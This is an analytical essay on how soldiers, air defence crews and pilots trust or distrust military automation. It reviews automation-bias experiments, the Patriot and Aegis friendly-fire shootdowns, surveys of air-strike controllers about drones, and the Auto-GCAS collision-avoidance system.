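The idea that AI education should help comes from an earlier and much larger study. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer in response to AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

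Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closer to relying on it the right amount. If so, a short introductory course could make soldiers worse at reviewing a machine's advice than no course at all.

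However, the curve shows only how often people switched, not whether they were right to. A switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse, so the fall from 25 to 16 percent could reflect better judgment or stubbornness. The study's appendix offers better evidence because it looks at whether the switches improved the answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the switches were improvements when AI background was low, which is no better than chance. That share rose to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, so those with more background did seem to be telling good advice from bad.

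The far end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets. The cadets are therefore a useful sample of the well-informed people who were scarce in the first study, although the researchers calculated the index differently in the two studies.

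The nine-country study also offers a rival explanation for the cadets' attention to testing, which is that people who can do the task themselves are more selective about advice. Civilians with a perfect practice score changed their answer about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 percent for one still in testing, while people who had done badly in practice treated the two alike. If skill also explains the West Point result, teaching cadets to recognise aircraft may have protected them more than teaching them about AI.

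### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment came somewhat closer to firing a weapon than picking "friendly" or "enemy" from a menu does. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon controlled from 500 metres away, and could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

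The cadets each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared near the patrol and pulled out a gun, a camera or a phone, and the cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and these labels were sometimes wrong.

The labels made no detectable difference for the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27, but the labels still had no significant effect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), an article on the same experiment, points out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will take notice of it, which these cadets apparently did not.

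The cadets ignored the machine but still judged poorly. In one set of clips, the stranger sometimes carried an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when he had a rifle and 32 percent when he had the camera, so the cadets shot the man with the camera about two times in three. A correct label could have prevented this, but the cadets did not use correct advice either. In the clear footage, the estimated benefit of a correct label over a wrong one was zero.

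Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets were hesitant to fire. They report that, in the clear footage, cadets decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have fired. This contradicts the result for the camera. The numbers make sense if they mean that 96.1 percent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot. In that case, almost a third of the shots were at somebody with a camera or a phone, and the cadets were too quick to fire.

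The labels might have failed to sway anyone for several reasons. The briefing warned cadets that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, much like the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The pace was slow enough that they could rely on their own eyes. They were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and more so with the blurred footage. Finally, 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in poor visibility, where many cadets said the labels did influence them.

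Like the West Point advice, the Australian labels were wrong about as often as they were right. This gave researchers plenty of errors to analyse, but it also made the advice unusually easy to resist. Armed forces would not knowingly field such an unreliable system. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a system that errs only once in 200 recommendations, when they have more reason to stop checking. It would be an improvement to use labels that are right 80 percent of the time, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest for future work.

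Bad advice can still persuade people who are unsure of what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a task designed to leave them uncertain, while a robot gave them random advice. The participants knew that the robot could be wrong. About two-thirds of them still changed their minds when it disagreed, according to a UC Merced announcement (2024). This figure covers only disagreements, so it is best compared with the 10 and 35 percent in the table above, not the 3.9 and 9.0 percent that the West Point researchers report, and it is still much higher than either figure in the table. Warning people that the machine could be wrong was evidently not enough to protect those who had little confidence in their own judgment.

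### Beyond the academies

Cadets have not done this work professionally. The largest recent experimental study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real decision-support system used in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

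In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

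This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. But the experiment compared responses to two sources and did not test whether people catch errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants approved 95 percent of the strikes proposed by officers and 85 percent of those proposed by the system. That would count as algorithm aversion in this experiment, but participants could still have approved most of the system's wrong proposals. It also would not show that they were too hard on the system, because they may have been too easy on the officers.

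The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract describes it as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation, but the gap would close whether the detail helped people recognise sound recommendations or made every recommendation look sound. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to include some recommendations that a careful reading of the details shows to be wrong.

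The armed forces already run exercises in which they could test this. In July 2025, the US Air Force held a four-day simulated battle near Las Vegas in which AI software gave targeting teams recommendations in real time. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) reports that the aims were to speed up decisions and reduce the mental load of making them. Those aims are reasonable, but a team can achieve both by accepting every recommendation. If the organisers had slipped 20 wrong recommendations into the exercise and counted how many wrong and right ones the teams rejected, they would have learned more about oversight by serving personnel than they can from any of these experiments.

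## Why did two air defence services come to trust similar machines so differently?

Most of those experiments lasted less than an hour per person, but air defence crews have worked for about four decades with machines that can pick out a target and fire at it. The US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Aegis, which runs on cruisers and destroyers, both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch an interceptor without a human command.

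Kahn and colleagues compared the two services and concluded that the Army's doctrine and training favoured the machine's judgment, while the Navy's favoured the crew's. They worked from manuals, staffing and accident reports and did not test any crews, so their comparison is good evidence of what each service taught but weaker evidence of what its people believed. Both services have shot down aircraft they should not have.

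### From radar contact to launch

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he divides a Patriot engagement into four stages.

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft, for instance, or a ballistic missile.
2. The crew or the computer works out whether it is hostile and whether the rules allow a shot.
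3. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it.
4. The interceptor flies towards the target, and the operator can still abort it.

Someone who is confused, or busy on the radio, therefore prevents a semi-automatic launch but permits an automatic one.

In semi-automatic mode a crew member approves the launch, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the computer can do the harder job of identifying the object. She may approve a shot only because the computer has labelled the object a missile.

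| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer identifies objects | One automatic identification mode | Separate functions that crews can switch on singly or together |
| Computer ranks threats, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Computer fires, person can halt it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Doctrine | Automatic by default, in 2002 guidance | Prefers decisions by the crew |
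| Staffing | Less experienced crews after 1991 | Several qualified officers and sailors identify each contact |
| Training | Rote drills | Warns that identification equipment can fail |

Kahn and colleagues say the two systems function very similarly, but the difference in the first row may matter. An Aegis crew can hand one task to the system and keep the others, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence what it does. This may partly explain the Army's trust in Patriot, since its crews could not easily trust the system with some tasks and keep the rest.

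### How the Army came to leave Patriot on automatic

Patriot's automatic mode used firing logic designed for a different job. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an operator gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, when people would accept almost any risk of a mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to confuse one object with another.

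Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

This changed when the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. During Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Scud missiles. Hawley says the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and then grew complacent.

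The Army had reasons for caution after the Gulf War. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. A software timing error kept one battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army seems to have learned little from them.

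In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper applying existing research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the developers of Patriot and its training to be careful with automatic mode, and "got nowhere". The Army instead reduced both its crews' experience and their training. Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly and had little practice at the difficult cases in which the computer might be wrong.

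By Hawley's own account, a technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He did not publish the paper until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check what the 1992 version said. But others support the substance of his argument. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills", and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster.

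### "Bring your launchers to ready"

In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

The crew had little to check the classification against. According to a British inquiry described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through another battery. They also received no friend-or-foe signal, the coded reply a friendly aircraft sends when a radar queries it. Either the Tornado's transponder had failed or the battery could not pick up the reply.

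Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery in response. Nobody was hurt. Ding's *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The pilots judged the system's reliability more accurately than the crews who trusted it.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This quickly put a person back in the loop without changing the software.

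About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire immediately. One launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker, searching for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot was killed.

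Under the standby arrangement, someone had to give an order to get ready before a launch. This formally provided human control, but the order did not require anyone to judge the target.

Brookings, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, instead says that Patriot recommended firing at the F-18 and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Kahn and colleagues also say that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he studied the shootdowns for the Army, but he was not there. The two versions may describe the same act, if investigators counted the order to the launchers as approval.

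Either way, nobody checked whether the missile was real. Hawley, a researcher, concluded that a poorly trained crew makes Patriot automatic in effect. Kahn and colleagues quote him as writing "semi-automatic", but he wrote "an automated system", which covers both the automatic and semi-automatic modes.

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it believed there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias, and points out that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The reprimand also dealt with only the fourth stage of the engagement, although the more serious misunderstanding was about the third.

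The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so this practically took Patriot out of the war. Within weeks, the American military had gone from trusting the system to fire by itself to hardly trusting it at all. Neither policy distinguished between targets that Patriot identified well and those it identified badly.

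Throughout this period, Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The Army has since changed its training to encourage crews to question the system, but Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. The general in charge of air defence training asked him how to keep crews alert during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening well, and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

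He wants to keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. He also wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to check more carefully.

### Nine missile attacks and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board's 2005 review helps explain why trust that might have suited one war was dangerous in another. The Army had deployed Patriot expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings, in the first 30 days of combat there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

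Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Even at that low rate, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real attacks, so almost a third of the warnings would be wrong. With 900 real attacks instead of nine, the same four errors would make up less than half a percent of the warnings.

The crew could not have seen this difference by looking at the machine. It would have been equally accurate in both wars, although its warnings would have been more likely to be correct in the second. A crew trained for the second war could reasonably fire on almost every warning, but would make serious mistakes by doing the same in the first.

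The real error rate is unknown, and many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery. But the actual record was not much better than the illustration. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which (18 percent) shot down friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Under a later Army manual, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule for aircraft would not necessarily have saved it.

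### What the Navy taught its crews

The Navy warned its sailors in a 1991 training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that the friend-or-foe equipment may not be working properly. If a contact does not reply, the manual advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at it, so that crews have another source of information.

But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Although the Navy taught crews that silence might be a malfunction, its distrust of the equipment did not make it more reluctant to fire. Assuming the contact is hostile makes some sense for a ship that one missile could cripple, but it puts friendly aircraft at risk whenever the equipment breaks down.

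Culture is also only one possible reason for the services' different habits. Patriot's most urgent job became stopping ballistic missiles, which Hawley agrees requires automation. A cruiser escorting an aircraft carrier often has friendly aircraft overhead, so the Navy has a strong reason to keep people involved in identification. Each service may have adopted habits that suited its usual work, then got into trouble when that work changed.

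### What the Vincennes crew got wrong

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

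Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, says that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the Vincennes crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. If so, the shootdown was much like the Patriot ones.

The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found otherwise. As Ding summarises it, Aegis gave the crew accurate data, including altitude readings that showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's radar operators, not Aegis, mistook the plane for an Iranian F-14, so the crew cannot have trusted a wrong identification by Aegis.

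Kahn and colleagues overstate the opposite view when they present the case as a bias against automation. Such a bias would mean the crew noticed the correct reading and refused to believe it, but the findings show only that they reported the opposite of what the system had recorded. The 1991 manual also cannot show that the Navy had taught this crew to be sceptical, because it appeared three years after the incident.

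To explain why trained operators thought the climbing plane was descending, the Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect, in this case an Iranian attack. Later analysts put more weight on the display, which showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. They may also have mistaken the plane's decreasing distance from the ship for decreasing altitude.

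Another reconstruction, by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, concerns the numbers that Aegis assigned to aircraft. The airliner was originally number 4474. Aegis may have automatically changed it to 4131, a number that another American ship had entered, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, when the Vincennes crew asked about 4474, they would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

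If that is what happened, the crew did rely on the system too much, though not in the way Kania describes. They assumed that a number still referred to the same aircraft, and nothing on the display alerted them to the change. This would be automation bias by omission. However, Dotterway's account is only a possible explanation. The Navy's investigation established what Aegis recorded, but why the crew misread it is much less certain.

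### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni force the Americans were fighting. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

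This time, investigators faulted sailors up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators also cited an "expectation and false belief" that two of those systems were working properly.

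The friend-or-foe system and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Yet The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the friend-or-foe system was not working, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

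A friend-or-foe system identifies friends, so a missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. A crew who knew that theirs had failed should have concluded nothing from a missing reply. Gettysburg's systems had tagged the jets "unknown", and observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. In 1991 the Navy had warned its sailors about this kind of failure, but the warning was of little use to people who did not know it had happened.

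Unlike the Patriot crews, Gettysburg's sailors do not seem to have followed a machine's recommendation to fire. Investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". He erred by relying on the picture the equipment gave him, and asking him to approve each shot did not correct it.

Having more people involved did not prevent the mistake either. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer responsible for the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes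 after the first report of the engagement.

The ship also had little practice with the aircraft it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, and its captain was surprised to learn that strike jets had been reassigned to air defence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of training together as a contributing cause.

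It is unclear whether the Navy punished the captain. Air Force Times says he "was relieved from his post" in January 2025, but Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) describes an at-sea change of command at the end of his tour. A Navy official said the service had held people accountable but declined to say how. The Navy also redacted much of the report, so the public can read its finding of over-reliance but not most of the evidence for it.

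The Gettysburg case makes it hard to speak of a single Navy culture of scepticism. Hawley lists flight-deck operations on aircraft carriers among his examples of unusually reliable organisations, which stay wary even when everything is going well. But on the same deployment as Gettysburg, the carrier Truman lost another jet when an arresting wire failed, and investigators cited poor maintenance and insufficient training. Wariness probably depends at least as much on the particular crew, and how recently they have practised together, as on the service.

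The 2026 war with Iran has brought more friendly-fire losses but so far no findings about crews' trust in air defence systems. In March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six aviators survived. Later press reports, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles, rather than a crew on the ground. In December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary investigation, quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

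### Did the trouble start with the software?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks explanations based on training and culture start too late, because engineers and procurement officials make most of the decisions that affect a system's safety before a crew first uses it. American weapons software has usually followed a "waterfall" process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators get to comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

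Ding argues that this process leads to accidents in three ways. It produces confusing displays. It leaves some hazards undiscovered because designers do not know how crews will use the system. Testers find other hazards too late for a redesign, so those hazards remain.

The Vincennes case supports his argument well. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served on ships with similar systems and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but the Navy deployed the display without the indicator. He says the Navy's part in reviewing the software requirements consisted of a document and one meeting of a few hours. Congress's auditors found that Aegis tests were unrealistic because crews could guess roughly when a threat would appear and from which direction. The auditors did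 most of their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped them much. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

Patriot also fits the argument. Its problems identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Tests had revealed the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

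But the Army had also left that risk out of its operator training, so crews were not told about a known fault that the developers had failed to remove. Ding replies that more experienced operators could not have done much better with so little time and information. This is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F-18, where a tactical director who understood what "ready" meant in automatic mode could have avoided the launch with the same software.

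The waterfall process cannot explain why the two services adopted different habits, since contractors used it to build both systems. It also cannot explain why the Army told crews not to use automatic mode in 1984 but to use it by default in 2002. Ding's evidence is better at explaining why both services had machines that were hard to supervise.

Ding's choice of cases also limits his argument. The three accidents he studies all involved waterfall software, and he contrasts them with one success, an Air Force tool for planning flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its programmers used comments from its users to fix an outage within 12 hours. But planning flights is very different from identifying missiles, and the evacuation lasted only 17 days. Patriot and Aegis have also operated for decades with few known disasters of this kind. To show how much waterfall development raises the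 risk, Ding would need to compare accident rates for systems built with and without it.

The Gettysburg case offers some support to both sides. A Navy official told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. But more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the investigators thought Gettysburg's crew and the rest of the strike group could have prevented the shootdown despite the faults. This evidence points to training and communication, although the other ships may just have been lucky.

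The two explanations are easier to reconcile if each is taken to address a different factor in the number of wrong shots. That number equals the errors that reach the crew multiplied by the share the crew fails to stop. Ding is mainly concerned with how many errors reach the crew and Hawley with the share that gets past it, though he criticises the waterfall process too. If 100 false targets reach crews and they fire on 60 percent of them, there will be 60 wrong shots, and halving either factor would prevent 30 of them.

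However, the two numbers are not independent. Hawley warns that long periods of successful operation make crews complacent, as he believes happened to the Army after Desert Storm. Suppose better software cuts the false targets from 100 to 50, but crews who rarely see one now fail to recognise 90 percent of them instead of 60. Wrong shots would fall from 60 to 45 instead of to 30, which is half the expected benefit. The Navy's repairs to Aegis should make another false picture less likely, but they will give its crews fewer chances to learn what one looks like, unless instructors create some in training.

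## Why do pilots and ground controllers accept some machines and resist others?

Patriot and Aegis crews had to use the systems their service gave them. Soldiers who direct air strikes can sometimes ask for one kind of aircraft over another, and F-16 pilots can switch off the software that takes over their controls to prevent a crash. Because these soldiers and pilots have some choice, it is easier to see which machines they accept and to ask whether their reasons are good.

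### Controllers who wanted a pilot overhead

A joint terminal attack controller directs aircraft onto targets, often close to friendly troops. A joint fires observer helps find targets but has no authority to control the attack. Both usually work on the ground, so a bomb that lands in the wrong place may kill them or the people beside them.

In research that ran from 2014 to early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked roughly 450 American controllers and observers whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various scenarios (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). The best-known result, quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), is that 63 percent preferred a crewed aircraft when both aircrew and ground troops were at high risk. Almost 90 percent preferred one when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to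 a passage quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018).

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can carry out a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "trust" is closer to an intention to rely on the drone than to the attitude most researchers call trust. A controller can be very confident in a drone and still be unwilling to use it. Suppose she thinks a drone would hit the right target 95 percent of the time and a crewed jet 98 percent. She might use whichever arrives first against an isolated bunker, but she has good reason to wait for the jet if her own platoon is 50 metres from the target.

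The researchers could not find the level of confidence at which controllers become willing to use a drone. There may be no single level, since people need more confidence when more is at stake. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) similarly discusses how changing conditions can shift both people's trust and their thresholds for it.

Macdonald and Schneider expected experience to make controllers more favourable to drones, but found no clear evidence that it did. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor experience controlling an armed drone in combat made a significant difference. On average, drones made up 20 percent of the aircraft that respondents had controlled. Controllers with a higher share preferred drones slightly more often, but a gap that large would appear by chance nearly a third of the time (p = 0.308).

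Personal contact gave a more suggestive result. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12 percent of crewed missions and 6 percent of drone missions, and had talked by phone or video before 30 and 13 percent. Among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots, the preference for drones doubled, but this too was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). If few people preferred drones, even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether contact with drone crews makes controllers more likely to prefer drones.

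### Do the strike records contradict the survey?

Askonas and Howard thought the respondents did not know drones well. Howard had controlled both kinds of aircraft in Iraq. Few drones were available outside special operations before about 2010, and the Marine Corps still had no armed ones of its own. The 20 percent average partly counters this objection. But a few special operations controllers with a great deal of experience could have raised the average while many others had none, and the researchers chose not to ask who belonged to such units.

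Askonas and Howard also objected to interviewers asking controllers whether they would prefer ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot in it. The controllers chose the one with a pilot. The A-10 is a ground-attack jet that troops are very fond of, and Askonas and Howard compare the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten horseless carriages. The comparison is good, although the horse might have been the better choice over rough ground at that time.

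Their most important objection is that a drone has a human pilot too. The controller talks by radio to a person who flies the aircraft and fires the weapon remotely. The survey measured trust in distant people at least as much as trust in machines, so it is weak evidence about trust in software that makes its own decisions.

Macdonald and Schneider replied that they knew this and had studied what controllers believed, not whether those beliefs were accurate. That is a reasonable aim for a survey. But their original Foreign Affairs article had urged policymakers to reconsider their commitment to an "unmanned future", and that advice depends heavily on whether the controllers were right.

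Friendly-fire records do not show whether drones are safer than crewed aircraft. Askonas and Howard count one documented drone strike on American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens of such incidents with crewed aircraft, but crewed aircraft also carried out far more strikes. Anderson and colleagues put the drones' share of Air Force strikes in the region at about 7 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. If that share had been 8 percent throughout, and crewed aircraft had caused 24 incidents, drones that were equally dangerous per strike would have caused about two, which is too close to the one documented to show that drones were safer.

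Anderson and colleagues include experienced pilots of the Predator and the larger Reaper, so they have expertise and a reputation to defend. They examined what controllers had done. When American aircraft attacked Islamic State fighters in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to put friendly forces at significant risk, and some hit within 25 metres of those forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes.

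These figures show that controllers relied on Reapers, while the survey measured what they preferred. The 70 percent is the share of Reaper strikes that were close to friendly forces, so it does not show how often controllers chose a Reaper over a jet for such strikes. Anderson and colleagues also explain why a controller might use a Reaper without liking drones: its Hellfire missile has a smaller warhead than the bombs that fighters usually carry. Still, anyone who calls in a missile 25 metres from friendly troops is willing to use the aircraft, and Macdonald and Schneider define trust as that willingness.

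The survey also had methodological weaknesses. It included observers, who cannot control an attack, and about half of Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. The researchers recruited people through other respondents, a method called snowball sampling that tends to collect groups of friends. Critics were responding to two magazine articles, because the researchers had not yet published the full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

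Both sides could be right about different years. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that drone crews once had poor training, and calculate that since 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4 percent as much training time per flight hour as fighters. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) adds that drone pilots see the battlefield through a "soda straw", a sharp but narrow video image, while a pilot in a cockpit can take in the surroundings much faster. A controller who knew this in 2014 had sound reasons to want a crewed aircraft near friendly troops, though better training and sensors would weaken those reasons.

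### Software that takes the controls

Fighter pilots had a different complaint about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which was that it takes control of the aircraft from them. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly an undamaged F-16 into the ground. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they gave many false alarms. Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control.

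The system works out how much time remains before it would be too late to pull up. As that time runs down, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's display. They meet with 1.5 seconds left, when the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

Engineers arrived at the 1.5 seconds by asking test pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up when they felt they had to, and then rate their anxiety. The ratings helped show whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, say the designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid a collision, even though preventing crashes is the system's purpose. The software acts only when a conscious pilot would normally have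 acted already, so it rarely interrupts someone who has the situation under control.

Even so, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation by American military researchers, reports "fierce resistance" from pilots during the development of Auto-GCAS, which began in 1983 or earlier. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers believed good pilots do not crash and so do not need such a system. Koltai's team also heard the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters eventually promoted Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety, partly because combat systems often had higher priority for funding.

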